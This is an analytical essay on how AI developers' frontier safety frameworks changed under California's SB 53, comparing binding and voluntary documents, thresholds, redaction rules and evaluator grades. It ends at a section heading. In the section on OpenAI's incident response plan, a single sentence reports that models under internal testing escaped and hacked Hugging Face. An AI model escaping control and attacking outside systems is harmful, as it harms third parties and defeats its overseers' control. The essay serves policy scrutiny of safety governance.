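Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet detailed such a plan. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then at version 2.2, was already public. The company announced that the new framework would be its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations, and that the older policy would stay voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be. On that account, the adherence duty has never applied to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

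Two months later, Anthropic gave a fuller reason in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It said it wanted to keep the policy focused on its most important measures against the worst risks, rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. A footnote adds that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, with existential threats as an example, and that Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents.

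The two documents do differ in subject matter. SB 53 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, a threshold far short of an existential threat. According to Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, the compliance framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. One document covering all of this would be long and probably hard to read. But both documents cover biological weapons, and Anthropic's explanation doesn't justify putting its detailed promises on that subject in the voluntary policy.

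Anthropic also may not be able to choose which document binds it. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy contains many such protocols. Anthropic calls the policy "our internal guidebook". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company wrote that it addresses state and European framework requirements through public documentation "including" the compliance framework, which leaves room for other documents. An attorney general could argue that a guidebook for managing catastrophic risk is a framework whatever its title. Anthropic would reply that the Act requires a framework and that it has published one. Anthropic's argument is probably the better one, provided the compliance framework covers all ten matters on the statutory list.

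### The charge that Anthropic's compliance framework is hollow

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, says the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. Anthropic also says the framework sorts model capabilities into tiers, and adds that it "explains our approach to mitigations". That could mean the framework sets firm rules, such as withholding a model in a certain tier until it has a certain safeguard, or that it only describes the safeguards Anthropic tends to use. Neither the December announcement nor the transparency page mentions an action that a tier requires, but this only weakly supports Gallagher's claim, because such short descriptions would not normally list those rules. The claim is best treated as Gallagher's reading.

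Even on that reading, the framework would bind Anthropic to something. Zhu codes a present-tense description of a practice as a full-strength commitment, because policy documents usually express standing promises that way. If Anthropic describes how it protects model weights and then stops protecting them that way, the attorney general could make the same argument.

The record of changes is worse for the binding document than for the voluntary one. Zhu found that the compliance framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that the three earlier texts are no longer on the portal that hosts the framework. Readers therefore can't check Anthropic's description of what it changed. If someone learned in August that Anthropic had skipped a safeguard in February, they would need the February text to know whether this was a breach. The attorney general could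 demand a copy, but a journalist would have to find one that somebody had saved.

Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison, or redline, for every revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced all 61 commitments from version 3.0 to version 3.1 and found five material changes, all of which the redline showed. A reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed one of these changes and learned only vaguely of another.

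### What the Responsible Scaling Policy lost and gained

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which was in force when SB 53 took effect, tied capability thresholds to required safeguards. As GovAI explains, one threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The policy also implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

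Anthropic kept some operative detail private before the adherence duty existed, so the duty can't explain that decision. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that the company maintained a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and shared the list only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Security explains this well, since a precise list of worrying capabilities could help someone trying to build a weapon.

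GovAI reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause language, the entry-level researcher threshold and the promise of an affirmative case. At higher thresholds, the policy had required security strong enough to stop thieves working for a state. Version 3.0 makes this a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. The policy also no longer covers nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and GovAI notes that a footnote had always let the company relax its requirements in some circumstances if a competitor went ahead without similar ones.

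Anthropic's December announcement reads a little oddly beside this. The company had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve and competition intensifies. Two months later it gave up its best-known commitment, and SB 53 was no obstacle, because the commitment was in the voluntary document. (It did not do so quietly. Anthropic published a redline and a long explanation.)

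Later versions became more exact in places. In February, a model crossed the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, replaces this with two tests, either of which is enough. One is whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, with automated research plausibly a large part of the reason.

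A footnote explains the doubling with an example. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, so effective scale would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. The baseline has to be the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

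The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons also became more specific. In February it referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May it has described a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that could use the model in place of a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world.

The July revision made the automated research threshold more exact but not stricter, because it settled a doubtful case in Anthropic's favour. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, so that overall progress stays constant, Anthropic will not treat the threshold as crossed. The company admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

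Anthropic's obligations when a model crosses a threshold are looser than the threshold itself. For automated research, it promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and a published risk report with outside review. It promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case that its own models are safe.

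These revisions count against the simplest version of the relocation argument, because Anthropic added numbers to a public document after SB 53 took effect. They are still consistent with a subtler version, because the adherence duty does not cover that document.

### How Anthropic redacts and reviews its risk reports

The voluntary policy sets out precise deadlines and who makes which decisions. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether development or deployment can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees who help choose the board, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies'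 models would pose much of the same risk anyway.

Anthropic publishes these reports with redactions. It may redact to meet legal obligations, including contracts with outside firms, and to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. Intellectual property includes "other confidential business information", and the list of reasons is expressly open-ended. The list in California's SB 53 is closed and would not obviously cover a contract or a commercial secret that fails the trade-secret test. Since July, Anthropic has promised to disclose the existence of each redaction. It also aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be very general. In practice, this may not differ much from California's duty to describe and justify redactions, which is also limited by the concerns that prompted them.

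Outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust decides whether a report meets that description. GovAI criticised these narrow conditions in version 3.0 and noted that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review of any report, which helps if the trustees use it.

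The review would be demanding. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with legal prohibitions or preserve Anthropic's legal rights. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust has to approve them. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including on whether its redactions were justified. Unlike officials in Illinois, they would have read the passages in question. They would also judge the company's reasoning about risk, which the Illinois audit doesn't require. This is close to the compromise in which outsiders see the full text on the public's behalf, except that Anthropic can change the arrangement with its board's approval.

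Employees can also check the public report against a fuller one. Until July, Anthropic was supposed to give all regular-clearance staff the unredacted report. It now promises that report to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material.

The table sorts Anthropic's operative detail by where it is. "Binding" means that SB 53's adherence duty applies.

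| | Public and binding (compliance framework) | Public and voluntary (Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4) | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Capability tiers for cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, the last with numbers | The list of specific CBRN capabilities that Anthropic kept under version 2.2 |
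| Required actions | An approach to mitigations, with no binding safeguard for any tier according to Gallagher | Keep current biological safeguards or better ones, publish risk reports, delay development in two competitor scenarios | Redacted parts of risk reports and of the safety roadmap |
| Deadlines | Changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update | Risk report every three to six months; analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Any dates redacted from the roadmap |
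| Decision rights | Internal governance, which SB 53 requires the framework to cover | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board and trust must also approve in some cases | None indicated |

### OpenAI's public summary

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The company said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations.

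OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has two legal roles, according to its introduction. For California, it is the framework "documenting OpenAI's technical and organizational protocols", a phrase that comes almost directly from SB 53's definition. For the European Union, it is the "publicly available summary" of a Safety and Security Framework, so there is a fuller document that the AI Office can read.

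It is hard to see how one text could be both the protocols and a summary of them. OpenAI is in effect reading SB 53 as requiring it to publish a description of its protocols, because if the law requires the protocols themselves, OpenAI would arguably have to publish more of the fuller document. Some of the unpublished material may concern only European requirements, so the gap relevant to SB 53 may be smaller than it looks.

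Cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control each have three published tiers, which are fairly informative. At the second cyber tier, for example, a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. At the third, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working attacks without human help. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and sets no tiers for it.

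OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, but none of them includes a score. The company tests models before deployment and has "pre-determined" which performance levels indicate that a model may have reached a new tier, but those levels are not in the framework. The invented company would be doing the same if it published "can break into reasonably well-defended networks" but left out the cutoff of 30 networks out of 50. Neither pair of documents has a clearer example of operative detail that exists but is missing from the binding document. OpenAI doesn't rely on the scores alone, however. It makes a "holistic judgment" that also draws on expert testing and other evidence.

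OpenAI's framework defines the required actions more vaguely than the tiers. OpenAI tailors its safeguards to a model's capability and deployment "as appropriate", and the framework uses the same phrase about fixing incidents, updating model reports and updating the framework itself. Its one firm rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable and sufficient, and the framework doesn't assign particular safeguards to any tier. Gallagher's criticism of Anthropic's compliance document therefore largely applies to OpenAI's too.

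### The incident response plan

OpenAI deals with safety incidents largely by reference to an unpublished AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff use the plan to decide whether an event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. The plan has its own definitions, which OpenAI says are "optimized for operational decision-making". A separate unpublished plan covers cybersecurity incidents.

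OpenAI writes that it "maintains" the incident plan, which by itself would commit it only to having one. But it also writes that it handles potential incidents, from triage to repair, "as appropriate according to the procedures described" in the plan, which sounds much more like a promise to follow it. If the plan required staff to alert an executive within an hour and they took a week, the attorney general could argue that OpenAI had broken its published framework. OpenAI could reply that "as appropriate" left the timing to its judgement. It could also rewrite the plan without changing the published framework, because the framework does not specify a version of the plan.

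Two months after OpenAI published this text, models it was testing internally escaped and hacked Hugging Face. A reader of the framework that week could have learned that OpenAI had response teams and would look for the root cause, but not who was supposed to take charge or how soon.

The framework does include some deadlines. OpenAI will review it at least every 12 months, publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, and decide every six months whether its most capable models need updated reports. These mostly restate legal duties. (The least plausible commitment in the document is "27/7/365" incident response, which is presumably a typo.)

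The decision rights in OpenAI's framework mostly concern the framework itself. OpenAI lists who may propose changes, has its legal department oversee them, and presents material ones to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. For launches, the framework states only that a model "may be approved", without naming the approver. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

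### The Preparedness Framework and the missing five months

The Preparedness Framework is more specific about who acts and when. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes version 2. OpenAI tracks models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Before deployment, a model that reaches the High level in any of these areas needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk, leadership makes the final decision and may accept that risk, and a board committee oversees the process.

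The second and third tiers for biological and cyber risks in OpenAI's binding compliance document closely follow the wording of High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore carried over these thresholds but omitted the rules on when each level requires safeguards. It also omitted a rare numeric threshold for self-improvement. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. The compliance document puts self-improvement under loss of control, where the top tier describes a model superior to the best human experts at most complex projects but gives no rate of progress.

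The compliance document is broader in other respects. According to Samadi, the Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The compliance document uses SB 53's much lower figures and also covers manipulation.

SB 53 required OpenAI to have a published framework from 1 January 2026, almost five months before this one appeared. OpenAI did not identify a predecessor in its May announcement. The Preparedness Framework is the most likely one, because METR listed version 2 as OpenAI's published safety policy in December 2025, and the February dispute over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the same framework. But OpenAI may have relied on another document or on several together.

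If the inference is right, OpenAI's duty to adhere to the Preparedness Framework ended in late May. Comparing versions of the framework would not reveal this, because OpenAI did not have to change the text. Replacing one legal framework with another looks like a material modification, for which SB 53 requires a published justification. In its announcement, OpenAI explains what the new document is for, but not why the old rules on High and Critical models should no longer bind the company.

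An attorney general might argue that the Preparedness Framework still binds OpenAI. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the binding one refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details about launch decisions. The Preparedness Framework is public, so OpenAI could not object that readers had no access to it. But OpenAI doesn't promise in the binding document to follow the Preparedness Framework, and a reference to further reading is a weak basis for a lawsuit.

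| | Public and binding (Frontier Governance Framework) | Public and voluntary (Preparedness Framework) | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control, without scores | High and Critical levels in three tracked categories | Test scores that suggest a model has reached a new tier |
| Required actions | No deployment above "acceptable" risk; safeguards "as appropriate" | Safeguards at High before deployment, and at Critical during development too | Incident procedures, and whatever else is only in the full European framework |
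| Deadlines | Yearly review of the framework, 30-day changelog, six-monthly check of some model reports | Set by stage of development more than by date | Any response times in the incident plans |
| Decision rights | Who proposes and oversees changes to the framework; no named approver for launches | Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides, board committee oversees | Who must hear about an incident |

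### What moved, what stayed voluntary and what disappeared

Neither pair contains a clear case of relocation. OpenAI has not published its pre-determined scores, its incident plans or its full European framework, but it does not appear to have published them before, so they are examples of omission. Anthropic's list of CBRN capabilities was already private before SB 53 took effect.

The nearest thing to relocation happened in October 2024, almost a year before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic's original policy had included precise testing rules, such as using 1 percent of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities and keeping a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. Version 2.0 replaced them with general requirements. Anthropic explained, in the changelog that Anthropic still prints, that specific methods can become outdated and that its most accurate tests change frequently.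 Staff presumably still have some rule for how hard to push a model in a test, so this detail may well have moved inside the company. (SB 1047 was probably still before the legislature or the governor while Anthropic drafted the change, so the prospect of a law might have played some part.)

Far more detail stayed public but outside the adherence duty. At Anthropic, this includes the numbers for automated research, the schedule of risk reports and the rules on who approves them. At OpenAI, it includes the safeguards required at High and Critical and the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and leadership. Outsiders can still read these rules, compare them and complain when a company breaks them, but the attorney general can't enforce them as part of the framework. Employees also lose some of their whistleblower protection. These losses are real, but they are different from the secrecy that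 the relocation argument predicts.

Other details disappeared, most importantly Anthropic's implied promise to pause, followed by the entry-level researcher threshold and the affirmative case that went with it. State-proof security is a borderline case because the public policy still includes it as advice to the industry. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological risks from the voluntary policy, but they are still in the compliance framework, where the adherence duty applies.

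### Competition, European drafting and legal caution

Competition explains most of what Anthropic dropped. The company itself gave this reason, and Gallagher quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The abandoned promises were also the most burdensome ones. SB 53 is a poor explanation for their removal, because they were in a document that Anthropic had already placed outside the law's adherence duty. The truthfulness duty might have mattered a little, since a company that no longer meant to pause would be unwise to keep implying that it would pause.

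The EU code explains much of the structure of OpenAI's compliance document. The document uses the code's four risk categories, as does a template that METR drew from the code in November 2025. One of the four is manipulation, which SB 53 does not treat as a catastrophic risk. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December but listed it by July, which suggests that it too was writing with Europe in mind. OpenAI may also have written a summary because the code permits one, and then used it in California to avoid writing a third document. If so, California's penalties had little to do with how thin the document is.

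But the code does not require a company to omit each tier's safeguards from its summary. METR's template covers both the tiers and their mitigations. OpenAI's full framework may do the same, in which case OpenAI removed the link between tiers and mitigations when it shortened the framework for the public. The AI Office could check by comparing the two versions.

Legal caution is the explanation that best fits the deadlines. Most of the deadlines in OpenAI's compliance document come from the law, and Zhu notes that Anthropic's 30-day changelog promise follows the statute's language almost word for word. Anthropic's voluntary policy adds several deadlines that SB 53 does not require. Anthropic promises to send a report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, to update the board every quarter on alleged breaches of the policy, and to publish a new version of the policy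 no later than the day it takes effect. These promises take little work to keep, but a busy team could easily break one by accident, so a cautious lawyer would want them out of an enforceable document.

A more mundane possible explanation is that people asked to write a compliance document list only what the law demands. The published texts don't show whether this or fear of a lawsuit is the reason. Either way, if Anthropic sent a report to its reviewers three weeks late, it would break a public promise, but California probably couldn't sue it for the delay.

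## Whether frameworks across the industry became thinner

Anthropic and OpenAI kept much of their operative detail public but outside the frameworks that bind them. If the relocation argument holds for the whole industry, the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other large developers should also contain fewer thresholds, deadlines and named decision-makers than they did before SB 53. Two groups of evaluators scored frameworks around the time the adherence duty began. They weren't trying to measure the law's effect, and their scores are probably too coarse to detect anything but a large change.

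### Scores before the duty began

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, and xAI 16. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. (G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 percent. SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as the study discloses.)

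One criterion is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, for every kind of risk it covers. The definition can be a number, such as a count of deaths, or a scenario. The scorer gives 0 percent if the framework never mentions risk tolerance, 10 percent if it only acknowledges the subject, and 25, 50 or 75 percent for increasingly full treatment. Excellent answers get 90 percent and exemplary ones get 100 percent.

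If the company with the 50 practice networks wrote only that it "keeps cyber risk at an acceptable level", it would probably score 10 percent. If it wrote that it would not release a model likely to add more than $100 million a year to the damage from hacking, and set a similar limit for every other risk, it would score near the top. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The overall score is a weighted average that gives equal weight to four groups of criteria: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

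The results suggest that companies had few numbers to remove from their frameworks. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining risk tolerance. A framework that combined the best answer any company gave to each criterion would have scored only 28 percent on risk analysis. The same combined framework would have scored 75 percent on governance, where the median was 20 percent, so a few companies had published a good deal about who decides what. If companies moved material from public frameworks into internal procedures, the change would probably be easiest to see in governance.

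Scores were also changing before SB 53 passed. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported in July 2025 that SaferAI had raised Meta's score from 14 to 22 percent in a year and given Anthropic 35 percent. That round also used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Both companies scored one point lower in the later study, a difference too small to mean much. Meta's earlier rise is hard to interpret because SaferAI's 2024 round also counted documents such as model cards and research papers.

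### Framework grades in December 2025 and July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade AI companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December, shortly before the adherence duty began, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out the following July. The table shows the grades for published safety frameworks.

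| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Did the panel grade a new text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes, a new version of the voluntary policy, plus the compliance framework |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | No, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 both times |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Yes, version 3.1 instead of 3.0 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes, a new framework from April 2026 |
| xAI | D+ | D | No, the framework of August 2025 both times |

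The five companies' average was essentially unchanged, rising from 1.90 to 1.94 on the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

The grading method changed little between the two editions. In both, reviewers grated the same four aspects of a framework, which the institute took from SaferAI, and decided for themselves how to weight them. But the panel shrank from eight people to seven, as two left and one joined, and not every reviewer graded every subject. In 2026 the institute also gave reviewers a list of the relevant requirements in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act, which may have led them to expect more.

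xAI's grade gives an idea of the noise. The version list in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) shows that the panel had already graded xAI's August 2025 framework in the earlier edition, yet the grade for the same document fell by one step. The one-step changes for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta may therefore mean very little. Other evaluators disagree by more than that. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

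The grades also don't distinguish binding documents from voluntary ones. The panel gave Anthropic one grade for both of its documents, and the SaferAI team scored only the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI published its compliance document six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and the panel graded the Preparedness Framework instead. If either company had moved a rule from its binding document to its voluntary one, its grade would probably have stayed the same. (The institute's notes describe Anthropic's binding CBRN tiers as including "required mitigations", which counts somewhat against Gallagher's claim that the tiers have none.)

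The written findings are more informative than the letter grades. According to the Future of Life Institute, the five companies published and updated "fuller frameworks" as American and European deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. "Fuller" fairly describes the new texts from Google DeepMind and Meta. The OpenAI and xAI texts that the panel graded can't have been made fuller in response to SB 53, because both were older than the law.

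The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as voluntary safety eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The companies did retreat, but this is weak evidence that they moved safety procedures from public frameworks into undisclosed internal ones. OpenAI weakened or abandoned its pledge in its April 2025 framework, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Some of the companies also now make pausing depend on what competitors do, so competition is the more likely cause.

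### Google DeepMind's single document

Google DeepMind is a cleaner test of whether frameworks became thinner than Anthropic or OpenAI because it seems to have only one framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, notes that the company doesn't appear to have published a separate compliance document, and tentatively welcomes this. If the company also uses its single framework to comply with SB 53, the law's duty to follow the framework covers all of it, and the company has no voluntary policy in which to put its riskier promises.

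The version history on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates version 3.0 to 22 September 2025, before the duty began, and version 3.1 to 17 April 2026, after it began. Version 3.1 is roughly a third longer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a five-step process for managing risk, a glossary, a stricter security standard that covers insider threats, and "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind (2025) announced these levels in an addition to its blog post about the previous version.

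Along with the added length, some commitments became stronger and others weaker. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) listed conditions under which the company would accept a dangerous model's remaining risk, but introduced them with "if, for example". The new version has only "if", so the list now reads as a set of requirements. This makes the adherence duty harder to meet, so legal caution probably doesn't explain the change.

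Google DeepMind loosened its rule for reassessing models. Under version 3.0, it would reassess a later version of a model if that version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Now it must do so only if it also believes the improvement could materially undermine its case for accepting the risk. Suppose one version of a model breaks into 20 practice networks and the next breaks into 33. The old text would almost certainly have required a new assessment. Under the new text, staff could decide that the existing safeguards still made the risk acceptable and not reassess the model. The company may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

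Google DeepMind has also stopped naming its decision-makers. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, named three internal councils that might review and approve its response plans, according to the Future of Life Institute. In version 3.1, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A new one-paragraph section on governance says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that a reader can't tell from this who may block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

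This is a better candidate for relocation than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's documents since SB 53. The names used to be public, and a company with clearly defined responsibilities has presumably written them down somewhere. But the company removed the names sometime between February 2025 and April 2026, possibly before the text of SB 53 was final.

The timing is clearer for the change Zhu noticed in the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, where "2x" was removed. Google DeepMind published that change on 22 September 2025, when the final text of SB 53 was public and a week before Newsom signed it. Legal caution is a plausible explanation, but the company had probably been drafting the revision for months, and the doubling had only ever been an example. Outsiders don't know whether staff still use the 2x figure.

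Other details were missing both before and after the duty began. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level, but neither version gives their values. Unless an earlier version included these values, the company left them out from the start rather than moving them out later. Version 3.1 also mentions "internal risk taxonomies" that help staff identify risks.

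### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's framework became more specific about who makes decisions. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute complained that decision-making authority under the framework was unclear. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April 2026, requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment and makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for carrying out risk assessments. The document is at least 40 pages long. Meta labels it version 2, which suggests that it replaces the July 2025 framework, though the institute's notes cite both.

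Meta's new framework defines its thresholds more precisely for hacking than for chemical and biological weapons. A model that scores below a set level on a simple group of hacking challenges counts as moderate risk or lower, while a more capable model faces a harder group. For chemical and biological weapons, the Future of Life Institute found no performance thresholds or named benchmarks, only a promise to combine automated tests, human studies and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

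Meta may have left out detail for security reasons, since this is the subject where disclosure might do the most harm. It may also have no fixed threshold for these weapons, perhaps because the tests are still immature. The framework mentions "internal use reports", which may be the basis for the summaries that SB 53 requires developers to send to the state.

xAI has the opposite problem, with numbers but few consequences. METR noted that xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most developers. Its August 2025 Risk Management Framework sets numerical thresholds for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control. But xAI doesn't tie these thresholds to particular safeguards or identify who approves a release. It also leaves itself room to deploy a model if the expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 5 percent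 for risk treatment, the lowest score of the twelve. An employee who learned that a model had crossed one of xAI's thresholds would not know from the framework what had to happen next.

xAI had also removed some specific capability thresholds from its earlier draft by the time it published this version. That was in August 2025, when SB 53 was still before the legislature and companies could only guess at its final wording. Because the institute graded this text both times, its grades don't show how xAI responded once the duty applied.

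Microsoft and Amazon have scores from before the duty but not after it, because the institute doesn't grade them. Stelling and colleagues scored both at the median. Microsoft got 28 percent for treating risks and 7 percent for identifying them, while Amazon got 23 and 11 percent respectively. METR recorded in December 2025 that both had published capability thresholds. These figures can't show whether any later framework from either company is thicker or thinner.

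### What the scores cannot measure

A longer or higher-scoring framework may contain less operative detail. Suppose the invented company deletes its 14-day deadline and the name of the officer who approves releases, and loses 10 points on governance. It also adds several pages about how it looks for unfamiliar risks, and gains 20 points on risk identification. Because each of the four groups counts for a quarter, its overall score rises by (20 − 10) / 4 = 2.5 points. The framework would appear to have improved, but outsiders could no longer tell that the retest on day 30 was late.

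The evaluators also see only public text, so two companies that publish the sentence "we retest where the results call for it" get the same score, even if one has a strict internal manual and the other has nothing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong private practices and a sparse document may score lower than one with weaker practices and a clearer document. They still think companies should publish the detail, even though it may expose them to liability, because frameworks are meant to provide that kind of accountability.

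Scores can also err in the other direction, because a company may publish a detailed promise and ignore it. SaferAI concludes that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. A low score is therefore poor evidence for either side of the dispute, since the published sentence is consistent both with a company hiding a rule, as critics may believe, and with one still working it out, as defenders may believe.

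Surveys offer limited evidence of undisclosed procedures. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its incident plans include escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. If that is accurate, at least some of the detail missing from OpenAI's public framework exists inside the company. But the answer doesn't give the thresholds or identify who leads a response, and the institute warns that it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

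Even perfect measurements of the public texts would not isolate the law's effect, because there is no comparison group of developers that resemble Google DeepMind and Meta and face the same competition but are not subject to the law's duties. Cohere and Magic are probably too small for SB 53's framework duties, but they scored only 8 and 11 percent, so they had little detail to lose. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no public frameworks of their own when the institute collected its evidence.

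In the same months, models became far better at finding software flaws, which gave companies safety reasons to rewrite their frameworks. The European Commission was also about to gain the power to fine the companies. The scores cannot show whether SB 53 caused the changes, because the same text of Google DeepMind's version 3.1 would have received the same scores without the law.

### The result that would have confirmed relocation

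To confirm relocation, outsiders would have needed evidence that most large developers dropped operative detail from their binding documents, that similar but exempt developers kept theirs, and that the dropped rules stayed in force internally. Even the first of these did not happen across the industry. Google DeepMind's missing councils and "2x" fit the prediction, but Meta's new decision-maker contradicts it, and the grades overall barely moved. Measurements this rough would probably have detected a general collapse in published detail, but probably not the loss of one deadline or job title at each company.

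The duties could also have stopped frameworks from improving, which would not show up as deleted text. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 51 percent, almost three times the median, by adopting the best published practice on every criterion, so companies have had plenty of precise wording to copy from one another. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the SaferAI team says it keeps its method fixed so that outsiders can track changes. Comparing scores on each of the criteria for thresholds and decision-making would be a much better test than comparing letter grades. If the companies under the duty had not improved on those criteria but had improved on the rest, legal caution would be a plausible explanation.

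## What outsiders have caught by reading published commitments

Disputes over particular models can show how useful a single published threshold or deadline is to the public, which evaluators' scores can't. Between August 2025 and February 2026, outsiders accused xAI, OpenAI and Google of releasing models without doing what their published frameworks required. How well outsiders could support each accusation depended largely on how precisely the company had written its rule and how much it had published about its own tests.

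### xAI's limit on dishonesty

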